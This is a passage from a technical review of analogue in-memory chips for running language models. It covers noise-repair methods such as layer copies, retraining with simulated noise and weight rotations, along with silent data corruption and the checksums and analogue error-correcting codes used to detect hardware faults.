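Retraining a large model is expensive, so Wu and colleagues looked for cheaper repairs. They began with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When σ was 1% or less, thinking mode made the model clearly more accurate on MATH-500 but also made it write 5 to 18 times as many tokens. At σ = 2% the benefit was gone. The model produced empty thinking sections and then repeated phrases such as "Therefore, the final answer is".

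They also put two worked solutions, written by a larger Qwen model, into the prompt. This shortened the noisy model's answers and cut the energy at σ = 2% from 2.63 to 0.60 joules, but accuracy was slightly lower at every noise level. When σ was 1.5% or less, the longer prompt used as much energy as the shorter answers saved, or a little more.

Wu and colleagues got better results by storing several copies of some layers and averaging their outputs. The errors in separate copies are independent, so averaging four copies halves the noise. The table gives their results for σ = 2%.

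| Arrangement | MATH-500, average try | MATH-500, at least one of eight tries | Energy | Chip area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, no noise | 51.5% | 78.4% | 1.43 J | 806 mm² |
| Arrays, one copy of everything | 11.4% | 30.9% | 2.63 J | 75 mm² |
| Four copies of attention | 25.1% | 51.9% | 0.45 J | 160 mm² |
| Four copies of feed-forward parts | 30.1% | 58.7% | 0.22 J | 193 mm² |
| Two copies of the first 7 layers | 17.7% | 39.0% | 1.94 J | 91 mm² |
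| Two copies of the last 7 layers | 10.9% | 28.1% | 4.58 J | 91 mm² |

Four copies use more energy per token than one, but the answers are so much shorter that total energy falls by a factor of up to 12.

Wu and colleagues recommend copying the feed-forward parts and the early layers. The feed-forward parts' larger size weakens the case for copying them. Four copies of attention and four copies of the feed-forward parts raise the average MATH-500 score by the same amount per square millimetre of extra chip, about 0.16 points. Copying the early layers improves the MATH-500 score more for the area used, but on IFEval and GPQA-Diamond it did no better than copying the middle ones. The clearest result is that copying the last seven layers didn't help.

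They then tested two other models, storing four copies of the first quarter of each model's layers. Qwen3 1.7B scores 74.0% on MATH-500 without noise and 19.0% with it, and the copies raised the noisy score to 53.8%. Llama 3.2 1B scores 15.8% without noise, and the copies only raised its noisy score from 7.6% to 8.5%. It is unclear why the method works so much better on Qwen3 than on Llama.

Averaging also has a limit that this simulation leaves out. Copies on identical arrays lose nearly the same voltage along their wires, so their average still contains that error.

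Another approach is to accept the noise and generate several answers. Büchel and colleagues generated up to 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem and used a second model, trained to judge solutions, to choose among them. On simulated PCM, the accuracy of unmodified Phi-3-mini rose from 18.3% with one answer to 41.4% with 256. Without noise it rose from 35.2% to 56.8%, so the gap narrowed only from 16.9 to 15.4 percentage points. Each extra answer also takes as much energy as the first.

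### Training a model to tolerate errors

Hardware-aware training continues a model's training with simulated array errors, so that the model learns to work despite them. Büchel and colleagues did this with Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. The companies that trained these models did not publish the training data, so Büchel and colleagues used text that the models generated themselves. Each model generated 20 billion tokens without a prompt, which is less than 1% of the amount it was originally trained on.

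They then trained a copy of each model on this text using distillation. The copy learnt to give every possible next token the same probability as the original model did, rather than to predict the text itself. In a smaller trial on a billion tokens of web text, the model trained without distillation scored 8 points lower on average.

Training on the noisy weights works as follows:

1. Add fresh random noise to every weight. Its standard deviation is 2% of the largest weight in the column for Phi-3-mini and 3% for Llama.
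2. Run the noisy model on a piece of text and compare its probabilities with the original model's.
3. Work out how each weight should change to bring the two closer, and apply the change to the noise-free weights.
4. Discard the noise and start again.

Because the noise is new each time, the model can't learn to cancel it. It can only move towards weights that still work when something shifts them a little. For a single weight w with a small noise of standard deviation s, the average loss (the quantity that training reduces) is approximately

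L(w) + ½ · s² · L″(w),

where L″ measures how sharply the loss curves around w. Suppose two settings of a weight have the same loss, but the curvature is 100 at one and 1,000 at the other. With s = 0.02, the noise adds 0.02 to the loss at the first and 0.2 at the second, so training favours the flatter one.

The other part of the method is weight clipping. After each update, the training program pulls any weight beyond a limit back to that limit, which is set between 2 and 3.5 standard deviations of the weight's column. This lowers the noise on the whole column. If clipping cuts the largest weight from 0.8 to 0.3, noise of 2% of that weight falls from 0.016 to 0.006 for every weight in the column. The clipped weight loses most of its value, but the other weights adjust to make up for it as training continues.

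Clipping during training helped more than adding noise. In a comparison on simulated PCM, the unmodified Phi-3-mini averaged 62.9% over nine tests. Training with clipping raised this to 65.4%, and adding noise as well raised it only to 66.0%. Büchel and colleagues also tried noise proportional to each weight's size, and it added no robustness. Both results suggest that the small weights need protection, because the noise is largest relative to their size.

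The table compares the models before and after this training. The last column shows results from a harder test than the previous column, because it also includes 8-bit converters.

| Model | Simulated memory | Test | Original, no noise | Original, noisy weights | Retrained, noisy weights and 8-bit converters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | PCM | average of nine | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
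| Phi-3-mini | PCM | GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | PCM | IFEval | 51.9% | 44.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PCM | average of nine | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PCM | GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | RRAM | average of nine | 70.0% | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | RRAM | GSM8K | 79.9% | 49.7% | 70.0% |

The RRAM rows come from an additional experiment on Phi-3-mini alone, with noise based on the NeuRRAM chip. Büchel and colleagues used the version of the model they had already trained with generic noise, without retraining it for RRAM. It recovered a little over half of the average loss and two-thirds of the loss on GSM8K, which is encouraging for the prospect of training a model once and running it on different kinds of memory.

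The experiment also helps show how noisy NeuRRAM's cells are for a language model. Büchel and colleagues tested the unmodified model with PCM noise multiplied by 1.5, and it scored 50.1%. The RRAM score of 59.7% lies between this and the score under normal PCM noise. Their formula puts PCM noise on a weight near zero at about 2% of the largest weight, so the RRAM noise on small weights is probably 2% to 3%. This is well below the 7% that NeuRRAM's overall spread suggests, and close to the highest level in Wu and colleagues' simulation.

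Retrained models also lose less accuracy when PCM noise increases or the memory drifts. With twice the normal PCM noise, the original Phi-3-mini fell to 33.6% and the retrained one to 58.1%. After a simulated year of PCM drift, the original scored 58.9% on ARC-Challenge, the harder version of ARC-Easy, and the retrained one scored 68.6%. Both had started at about 84.5%.

Training for ordinary low-precision chips does not give the same protection. Büchel and colleagues compressed Phi-3-mini to 4-bit weights with SpinQuant, a method that doesn't retrain the weights. The compressed model averaged 63.3% without noise but 28.7% with PCM noise, far below the unmodified model.

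### Rotating the weights

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining altogether. They rewrite each matrix multiplication so that it gives the same answer but puts easier numbers on the array. In their method, a layer that should compute Wx computes

R_outᵀ · (R_out · W · R_inᵀ) · R_in · (x − μ) + W · μ.

Here μ is the average input, and R_out and R_in are rotation matrices, so multiplying by either one and then by its transpose changes nothing. The array stores the middle bracket, R_out · W · R_inᵀ, and digital circuits compute everything else. With exact arithmetic, the rotations cancel and the two terms with μ cancel, leaving Wx.

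The gain comes while the weights are rotated. One of these rotations takes a group of four numbers and subtracts each from half their sum. For a column of weights 8, 1, 0 and −1, half the sum is 4, so the rotated weights are −4, 3, 4 and 5. Applying the same rotation again restores the original weights.

The largest weight has fallen from 8 to 5. If the noise is 2% of the largest weight, the noise on every weight in the column falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Undoing the rotation doesn't increase the noise. Each recovered number contains half of each of the four errors, some with a minus sign, and four independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 combine this way into an error with the same standard deviation.

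The same thing happens at the ADC. If an input of 1 enters the column, the four outputs are −4, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 8, 1, 0 and −1. The ADC needs a range of 5 instead of 8, so the same number of levels lie closer together. The effect is larger in real layers, because the rotations mix up to 256 numbers at a time. In the feed-forward parts of Qwen3 1.7B, rotating the outputs lowered the typical ratio of the largest ADC input to the average one about fourfold. Rotating both inputs and outputs lowered the typical ratio of the largest weight to the average one by a factor of 2.9.

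Centring, which means subtracting μ, removes the part of the input that is always the same. Suppose an input stays between 9 and 11. A weight error of 0.1 then causes an output error of about 1. If we subtract 10 first, the array only receives numbers between −1 and 1, and the same weight error causes an output error of at most 0.1. The product W · μ is the same for every input, so a digital computer can work it out exactly, just once, and add it to each output. In Qwen3 1.7B, μ makes up about a third of the squared size of the inputs.

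Rotations are common in methods for digital chips, and SpinQuant itself uses them. Karfakis and Gupta argue that the digital versions fail on arrays for two reasons. One is that the usual rotation takes errors that are the same in every column, such as those from a chip subtracting a slightly wrong offset from all of them, and gathers them into one output. It does this because it contains a row of equal entries. With 256 columns, that output gets 16 times the error. When all four columns have the same error, the rotation in the example above leaves it unchanged, and Karfakis and Gupta use larger versions with this property. In a test on an image classifier with a fixed offset on RRAM, accuracy was 0.0% with the usual rotation and 82.7% with theirs.

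The other problem arises when a rotation crosses the boundaries between arrays. Rotating a whole input vector spreads one unusually large input over every array, so all their ADCs need a wider range. In Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the ADC error in part of each feed-forward layer by 62%. Karfakis and Gupta therefore rotate the inputs only within each array.

They also keep the first token of every prompt off the arrays. In Qwen3 1.7B, one layer receives values of up to 17,616 for this token and no more than 9 for the others. Including it made the DAC range almost four times wider than the other tokens need. The first token is the same in every prompt, so the chip can compute its results digitally once and store them. In a PCM simulation with 6-bit ADCs, keeping this token off the arrays was enough to cut the model's perplexity from about 230 to 22.

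The full method raised Phi-4's score on simulated RRAM with 6-bit ADCs from 27.0% to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% in floating point. It adds less than 1% to the operations of the models tested, because rotating a group of 256 numbers takes only about seven additions per number and no multiplications.

Retraining still seems to do slightly better, at least on small models. Karfakis and Gupta reproduced Büchel and colleagues' PCM set-up and compared the two methods on four multiple-choice tests. Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% with rotations and 79.7% with retraining, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 42.8% and 45.5%. Karfakis and Gupta had to raise the noise by 10% to match the published scores of the unmodified models, so their set-up is not quite the same as Büchel and colleagues'.

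### Adapters trained on the array

Training only an adapter takes less computation than retraining the whole model, because the original weights stay fixed. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the adapters on analogue arrays too, in simulations that don't specify the type of memory. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, their adapter has about 65,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the matrix.

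Training weights on an array adds the problem that a single update can be too small for a cell to record. In Li and colleagues' simulation of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest change a cell can make is 0.02, while a typical update is around 0.0001, so almost every update rounds to zero. They therefore add up the updates in digital memory and write to the cell only when the total reaches a full step, which may take hundreds of updates. When they left this out, the model did not answer a single question exactly right. Writing less often would also reduce wear on RRAM cells.

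They also shrink unusually large inputs and enlarge the matching weights to compensate, and send the eight channels with the most frequent outliers through a separate path. One test scored Llama 3 8B's answers to general-knowledge questions by their word overlap with the correct answers. With a 7-bit DAC and 2% input noise, the model scored 24.5 without these steps and 43.6 with them, compared with 47.8 with perfect converters.

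In this test, only the attention weights of the first six blocks, about 3% of the model, were on arrays. The separate path for outliers had perfect converters, which no real chip has. The adapters also learned the question-answering task while they learned to compensate for the hardware's errors, so the scores do not separate repair from ordinary learning.

Li and colleagues' rescaling also conflicts with the advice of Karfakis and Gupta, who warn against moving large values from inputs to weights because that raises the noise on all the other weights. Li and colleagues' simulation mainly disturbs the inputs and the updates, so it may not show this added noise. The rescaling would probably help less on RRAM with noisy cells.

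### What is left after repair

Repaired models score close to the originals on multiple-choice tests, but fall further behind when they have to write out solutions. After retraining, Phi-3-mini on simulated RRAM still scored 10 points lower on GSM8K than the original without noise. On MATH-500 with PCM noise, it scored 27.5% with one answer per problem, compared with 35.2% for the original. Llama 3.2 1B lost a third of its GSM8K score.

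Noise caused only part of this loss. Even with noise-free weights, the retrained Llama scored 36.3% on GSM8K, against 45.8% for the original. Retraining and the 8-bit converters therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, and noise lowered it by another 5.6. Retraining also changes the model slightly, so its developers would have to test it again. Büchel and colleagues repeated some safety tests and found that the models' refusal rates had changed.

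Rotations don't have this drawback, since the rotated model would match the original exactly on perfect hardware. But Karfakis and Gupta measured accuracy on language models only by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so they did not test whether a rotated Phi-4 can finish a long solution, or whether its answers grow longer as Qwen3's did. Neither study tried rotating a model that had also been retrained.

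Neither study includes stuck cells. Büchel and colleagues also leave out voltage drop along the wires, but Karfakis and Gupta test it in an appendix. On PCM arrays it changed the accuracy of an image classifier by less than 0.4 points, even with twice the usual wire resistance. But their PCM cells conduct at most 25 µS, while the RRAM cells in their main tests reach about 90 µS, so the wires in an RRAM array would carry several times as much current. For language models, they calculated the error in single layers but not the effect on test scores.

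### From 14 billion weights to a trillion

The largest model in these studies has 14 billion weights, and the largest models in use may have a hundred times as many. Karfakis and Gupta found that their method works better on larger models, as the table shows for simulated RRAM with 4-bit ADCs, the hardest setting they tried. Guessing scores about 25%, so the last column gives the remaining loss as a share of the score above 25%.

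| Model | Weights | Unmodified | With rotations and centring | Floating point | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 24.2% | 42.0% | 50.1% | 32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 23.7% | 48.2% | 59.0% | 32% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 24.9% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 24.4% | 63.1% | 70.7% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 31.5% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 7% |

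The trend is clear, but it rests on five models from three companies. Phi-3-mini did as well as Qwen3 8B with half the weights, so how a model was trained may matter as much as its size. On PCM with the same 4-bit ADCs, Phi-4 scored 58.1% without any repair, while the other four models were near chance. Without Phi-4, the table would show an improvement between 2 and 4 billion weights but no further improvement above that.

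Wu and colleagues' results, however, suggest that size alone gives little protection on long written answers. At σ = 2%, Qwen3 0.6B lost 78% of its average MATH-500 score, and Qwen3 1.7B, which has almost three times as many weights, lost 74%. This doesn't contradict the table, because both models are very small and neither had been repaired.

There are some reasons to expect large models to tolerate these errors. Random cell errors don't grow relative to the sum as matrices get bigger. Larger models also tend to solve easy problems with a wide margin, so a small disturbance changes fewer answers. But larger models have more layers for errors to pass through, and people give them harder and longer tasks, where the margin is smaller and a single bad step does more harm. I expect these disadvantages to outweigh the advantages on long tasks, but these studies can't settle it.

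Retraining should be affordable even for very large models. Büchel and colleagues used 96 older Nvidia V100 GPUs for about 230 hours to retrain Phi-3-mini, and report that eight A100s do the work of 48 V100s. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights and 20 billion tokens are still enough, a trillion-weight model would take about a million A100-hours, or 1,000 A100s for six weeks. That is a lot for a university but not for a company that trains such models. It is uncertain whether 20 billion tokens would be enough. For Llama 3.2 1B, using 40 billion tokens instead brought no further gain on average, although the maths score rose slightly.

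Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small digital or analogue layer chooses the experts that process each token. An error in that layer could send a token to the wrong expert. The models that Wu, Büchel, Karfakis and their colleagues tested have no such layer, so their tests didn't measure this kind of error.

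## Silent errors and the hardware checks that look for them

A silent error is a wrong computation that triggers no warning and produces a plausible output. Digital chips occasionally make such errors too, and many of the methods for catching them rely on the chip giving exactly the same answer whenever it repeats a calculation. An analogue array doesn't do that, so a check on its outputs has to separate real faults from the small errors that the array makes all the time.

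### Silent errors on digital chips

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies hardware faults by their outcome, using the categories of the Open Compute Project, an industry group. Some faults don't affect the output. Protective circuits correct others. If the circuits detect a fault but can't correct it, the system reports an error. A silent error changes the output without triggering any of these protections.

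In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta separately reported that a few processors in their data centres did some calculations wrong without any sign of a fault. In one of Meta's cases, a processor core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated a file with data in it as empty and skipped it.

Ordinary memory stores extra bits that let it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that this protection can fail when three or more bits flip, and that it doesn't cover mistakes during a calculation. Such mistakes are rare on any one chip but common in large training runs. Google reported a disruption from silent errors every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta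 reported six in a 54-day run.

To find out what silent errors look like, Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. In each simulation they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small test programs. About 25,000 runs ended in a silent error, and about 28,000 hung or reported an error. Of the 600 million values that the silent errors corrupted, about 51% had turned into zero, 48% into some other ordinary number, and only 1% into infinity or the code for "not a number". Software often checks for infinities and "not a number", but that check would miss nearly all of the corrupted values. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% differed in a single bit, although many simulations of hardware faults flip only one.

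The damage also depends on which bits flip. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a language model with 60 million weights. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, measurably worsened the model. One flip there can multiply a number by 65,536.

The surest way to detect a silent error is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect errors during training with less computation. It repeats only the calculation of attention's queries and keys, and compares compact fingerprints of the two results. To check the rest of the forward pass (the computation from input text to output), it measures how much each of four layers changes the size of the token vectors, and compares these measurements with those from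 the other GPUs in the run, which hold the same weights.

They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B by flipping four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 numbers at a time.

| Numbers corrupted at once | Forward faults caught, Llama 3.2 1B | Forward faults caught, Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All sizes | 71% | 63% |

There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps. The whole method, which also protects the backward pass, slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

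The repeated calculation caught every fault in the queries and keys. Those faults did the most lasting damage to the model but hardly changed the loss when they happened, so anyone watching the loss would have overlooked them. All the misses were in parts of the model where the program only monitored sizes or ran no check.

### Why an array needs a threshold

A check on an analogue array needs an error threshold, because an exact comparison would report errors even when nothing is broken. Read noise makes two results of the same calculation differ, and programming errors make almost every output slightly different from the exact digital result. The check will miss any fault whose effect stays below the threshold.

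Faults on an array are also harder to notice than faults on a digital chip. An ADC always returns one of its levels, so an array never outputs an infinity or "not a number". On a digital chip, a flipped exponent bit can make a number very large, but an ADC reading can't be wrong by more than the ADC's range. This limits the damage from one bad reading, but also makes it look like a normal one.

Roth (2020) defines this problem precisely in *Analog Error-Correcting Codes*. Every output may have an ordinary error of up to δ, which the neural network can tolerate. A few outputs may also have an outlying error, for example from a stuck or shorted cell. The check has to find every outlying error larger than Δ without mistaking ordinary errors for outlying ones. It may miss smaller outlying errors, so a good check has a small ratio Δ/δ.

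### The checksum column

The simplest check adds one column to the array. Each output is y_j = Σ_i W_ij · x_i. In each row, the extra cell stores the sum of that row's weights, c_i = Σ_j W_ij. The extra column's output is then

Σ_i c_i · x_i = Σ_i Σ_j W_ij · x_i = Σ_j y_j,

which is the sum of all the other outputs.

In the small array from the first section, the inputs are 2 and 1. One column holds the weights 5 and 2 and outputs 12, and the other holds 1 and 4 and outputs 6. The checksum column holds 5 + 1 = 6 and 2 + 4 = 6, so it outputs 6 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 18, which equals 12 + 6. If a damaged cell makes the first column output 9, the two columns add up to 15 instead of 18. The mismatch of 3 shows that there is a fault but not which column it is in.

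*Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) uses a second kind of checksum to locate the fault. Each entry in an extra array is the sum of the weights at the same position in several other arrays. The checksum inside each array shows which array is faulty, and the extra array shows which column. If only one column is wrong, the mismatch equals that column's error, so digital circuits can correct the output.

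In a simulation of RRAM running ResNet-20, an image classifier with 4-bit weights, hardware errors lowered accuracy to 64% of its original value. The checksums detected 97% of the errors and restored accuracy to 96% of the original. The checksum designs needed 112% to 225% more cells, depending on how many arrays shared an extra array. Keeping three copies of everything and taking a majority vote needs 200% more. Protecting only the two most important bits of each weight took 69% to 125% more cells but detected only 47% of the errors.

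The check by Parrini and colleagues raises an alarm whenever the two totals differ. This is practical if rounding has already removed the ordinary errors, as it can when a chip reads a few one-bit cells at a time. It doesn't work for arrays that store whole weights as continuous conductances and read many rows at once.

### How noise hides a fault

Suppose an array has 128 data columns and one checksum column, and each output has an independent ordinary error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The mismatch contains all 129 errors, so its standard deviation is √129, or about 11. If the alarm goes off at four standard deviations, the mismatch has to reach 45 units. A fault that shifts one column by 20 units would be obvious if the correct output for that column were known, but it sets off the alarm only about 1% of the time, because the ordinary errors have to add another 25 units in the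 same direction.

Giving each checksum fewer columns to cover makes it more sensitive.

| Data columns per checksum | Checksum columns needed for 128 data columns | Standard deviation of the mismatch | Alarm at | Chance of catching a 20-unit fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 11.4 | 45 | 1% |
| 32 | 4 | 5.7 | 23 | 30% |
| 16 | 8 | 4.1 | 16 | 80% |
| 8 | 16 | 3.0 | 12 | 99.6% |

With 16 checksum columns, the array needs an eighth more cells and an eighth more conversions.

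These figures are optimistic because the table assumes that a checksum column is as accurate as the others, even though it has to store much larger numbers. If the weights have random signs, the sum of 128 of them is typically about 11 times as large as one weight. The designer has to shrink these sums to fit the cells' conductance range, and scaling the output back up makes its error about 11 times larger. The mismatch then has a standard deviation of 16 instead of 11. Spreading each sum over several columns avoids this but takes more cells.

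The alarm threshold of four standard deviations is also too low for a large model. With purely random errors, a mismatch passes it about once in 16,000 readings. A model with 7 billion weights, stored in blocks of 128 × 128, fills about 430,000 arrays. Even if each array does only one check per token, there would be about 27 false alarms per token. Reducing this to one false alarm per thousand tokens requires a threshold of about six standard deviations, at which the single checksum column would catch the 20-unit fault about once in 90,000 tries.

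### Codes that guarantee detection

The calculation above treats errors as random. Roth asks what a check can guarantee if every ordinary error may be as large as δ and all of them may have the same sign. With δ = 1 unit, 128 data columns and one checksum column, the ordinary errors can add up to 129 units, so the threshold must be 129 units to avoid any false alarm. Those errors can also offset up to 129 units of a fault, so only a fault larger than 258 units is certain to be caught.

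If r of an array's n columns are check columns and each covers an equal share of the data columns, the guarantee of detecting a single error starts at 2n/r times the tolerated error. With eight check columns for 128 data columns, that is 2 × 136/8 = 34 times the tolerated error. *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other way of filling the check columns lowers this threshold when r divides the number of data columns, as 8 divides 128. Engineers who only want to detect a single fault can therefore use plain checksums.

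Locating a fault is harder than detecting one. In one of Roth's constructions, each data column takes part in two checks, with a plus or a minus sign in the second. When two checks fail, only one column belongs to both with the right combination of signs, so it must be the faulty one. For 128 data columns this takes 14 check columns, an 11% increase, and correct location is guaranteed for faults of 42 units or more. The same 14 columns could detect a fault of more than 22 units if they didn't also have to locate it.

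With very few check columns, locating a fault is hopeless on a wide array. Two check columns for 128 data columns can only guarantee to locate a fault about 6,850 times as large as the tolerated error. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy*, show that this gets worse with width at a fixed rate. If the number of check columns r stays the same, the smallest error that a code can be sure to locate grows at least as fast as

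n^(1 + 1/(r − 1)).

With two check columns, it therefore becomes four times as large when the array's width doubles, and with three it becomes 2.8 times as large. Existing codes match this rate, so better codes can improve only the constant factor.

A general formula covers several faults at once. Roth, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, start from the set of outputs that a fault-free, noise-free array can produce. If the code has to locate τ faults, let m = 2τ, and if it has to detect a single fault without locating it, let m = 1. For each possible output, divide the largest entry by the one m places below it in order of size, and call the largest ratio that any output can reach h_m. The guarantee then starts at

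Δ/δ = 2(h_m + 1).

For the single checksum column, one possible output has 128 in one data column, −1 in the other 127, and 128 − 127 = 1 in the checksum. Its largest entry is 128 times the next largest in magnitude, so h₁ = 128 and the guarantee starts at 2 × 129 = 258, as before. This code is weak because a legitimate output can have one large entry and many tiny ones, so a large fault in one column can look like a legitimate output with a little ordinary noise.

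The general method for calculating h_m for a given code solves one optimisation problem for every way of choosing m columns and singling out one of them, which comes to about 55 million problems for m = 4 and 136 columns. Codes with a regular structure have shortcuts. *Multiple-Error-Correcting Codes for Analog Computing on Resistive Crossbars* (2024) presents several families of codes that can locate more than one fault. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out exact guarantees for codes based on polygons and on solids such as the icosahedron. The solids give only very short codes. The icosahedron code uses six columns to carry three independent outputs, so it doubles the size of the array.

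### A code on a real chip

Almost all of this work is mathematics. An exception is *Analog error correcting codes for defect tolerant matrix multiplication in crossbars*, in which Li, Roth and colleagues tested a code on a chip with tantalum-oxide RRAM cells. Their code adds four check columns to every seven data columns. The chip ran a small network that classifies handwritten digits and scores 98.20% when run in software.

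Li, Roth and colleagues then set one cell to 200 µS, twice the highest conductance the network uses. The network scored 90.31% without the code and 96.21% with it. In a second experiment, they injected extra current into the columns to imitate passing noise, and the code raised accuracy from 73.12% to 97.36%. That is slightly better than the 96.92% the chip scored with no injected noise and no code. They attribute the difference to the code also correcting large errors from the wires and the cells' curved response.

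The damage from a faulty cell depends heavily on its position. In a simulation of the same network, the most damaging single faulty cell lowered accuracy to 44.03%. The code handles one faulty cell at a time, so the chip should rewrite the damaged array before another cell fails. The code adds four check columns for every seven data columns, which makes the array 57% wider, although wider arrays need proportionally fewer check columns.

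Error-correcting codes can also work on the digital side of the ADC. *Improving compute in-memory ECC reliability with successive correction* (2022) models codes that correct up to three errors, using variation measured on commercially made RRAM arrays. The codes cut the rate of wrong bits more than 16,000-fold, but increase area by 29.1% and power by 26.3%.

### Faults that every checksum misses

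Checksums compare the columns of an array with one another, so they can't detect an error that scales every column by the same factor. If every cell in the small array loses 5% of its conductance, the outputs 12, 6 and 18 become 11.4, 5.7 and 17.1, and 11.4 + 5.7 is still 17.1. The analogue codes have the same weakness, because multiplying a valid output by 0.95 gives another valid output. Most of the drift in phase-change memory is a uniform loss of this kind.

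The checksum can't detect a broken row either. If the row with the input 2 loses its connection, the columns output 2 and 4 and the checksum column outputs 6. The checksum still matches because the array has correctly multiplied its weights by the wrong input. The curved response of RRAM cells has much the same effect, since it distorts an input in the same way for every column.

Many separate faults can also combine to produce an output that looks valid. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which an array stores 12 copies of one column and the right output is 0. Seven copies read 5 and five read 3. Every reading is within 1 of 4, so the decoder accepts 4 as the output and reports no fault. All 12 copies are wrong, and the code in this example can handle at most six faulty ones.

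### Known test inputs and reference columns

To detect a uniform fade, the chip needs a reference that doesn't fade. It can record the outputs for a few fixed inputs soon after programming, keep them in digital memory, and repeat the same inputs later. In the example, the first column gave 12 at the start and now gives 11.4, which reveals the fade. The test also reveals a broken row if one of the inputs uses that row.

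Repeated tests can be much more sensitive than checksums. Programming errors affect the recorded and new outputs equally, so they cancel when the two are compared. Averaging 100 readings reduces independent read noise tenfold. If read noise causes all of the 1-unit error in the earlier example, a lasting shift of one unit will stand out clearly, whereas the checksum usually missed a shift of 20 units.

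These tests take little time. With ten random input patterns, each turning on half the rows, any given row would have about a one in a thousand chance of going untested. Reading each pattern 100 times takes 1,000 readings per array. A chip that feeds in 8-bit inputs one binary digit at a time needs eight readings per token, so the test uses as many readings as 125 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the test takes at most 2.5 seconds, and running it every hour would use less than 0.1% of the chip's time.

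Test inputs only show the state of the array during the test. They reveal stuck cells, drift and other lasting faults, but a one-second disturbance has only about a one in a thousand chance of overlapping with an hourly test. Similarly, a chip that passes its test when cool may give different outputs after an hour of heavy use has heated it.

A reference column provides a similar check on every reading. All its cells hold the same known weight, so its output should be that weight times the sum of the inputs, which digital circuits can work out by addition alone. If both cells in the small example hold the weight 3, the column should output 3 × (2 + 1) = 9. After a 5% fade it outputs 8.55, and if the row with the input 2 fails, it outputs 3.

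A reference column adds less than 1% to the size of a 128-column array, plus an adder. It reveals errors that affect the whole array but can't detect a stuck cell in another column, so it complements a checksum and can't replace one. In RRAM cells like Falcone and colleagues', the average conductance loss mostly cancels when two cells store each weight, so a reference column made of single cells can give misleading results by showing a loss that does little harm to the actual outputs.

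### Repeating the calculation

After a check raises an alarm, the simplest response is to run the same calculation again. This corrects a temporary error, but a stuck cell gives the same wrong result each time. The only remedies then are to rewrite the array, bypass the cell or correct the output digitally. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step after an alarm works well on digital chips. A language model running on an array could recompute a token in the same way. Repeating every calculation, even without an alarm, would double the array's energy use and still miss all lasting faults.

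Vo and colleagues use repetition to cancel errors instead of detecting them. Let A be the matrix and x the input, and let Ã and x̃ be the versions that the cells store, with errors a and e. Their method computes three products and combines them as

Ãx + Ax̃ − Ãx̃ = Ax − a·e.

Only the product of the two errors now remains, so if each is about 10%, the remaining error is about 1%. In simulations, this and a further smoothing step cut the error on the first test matrix from 49% to 3% for one RRAM material and from 60% to 2% for another.

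But this method would quickly wear out the cells in a chip running a language model. To get Ax̃, the chip writes the input into the cells and feeds in the matrix, then writes the matrix back for the other products. This rewrites every cell at least twice per multiplication. At 50 tokens per second, cells that last 100,000 writes would wear out in about 17 minutes.

Digital hardware can check an array without these problems because it can hold exact copies of the weights. Recomputing every token on a GPU would use about 25 times as much energy as Chong and colleagues' simulated accelerator, so the accelerator would no longer save energy. Recomputing one token in a hundred adds about 25% to the accelerator's energy use, or about 6% if the GPU checks many texts at once. This sampling would find a lasting fault that clearly changes the model's predictions, but it would miss most passing faults,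 which are likely to fall on the other 99 tokens. The analogue and digital predictions will also never match exactly, so this comparison needs a threshold too.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the checksum in digital memory. For an array of 128 × 128 weights, digital circuits would multiply the 128 inputs by the 128 stored row sums and compare the result with the total of the array's outputs. That takes 128 digital multiplications to check 16,384 analogue ones. The stored sums don't fade, so a 5% fade in the array makes the total of its outputs 5% too small, and a broken row also causes a mismatch. But the mismatch still includes the ordinary errors of all 128 columns, and when positive and negative outputs nearly cancel, a fade hardly changes their total. A 7-billion-weight model would also need roughly 110 megabytes of memory to store its approximately 55 million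 row sums at two bytes each.

### Errors that raise no alarm

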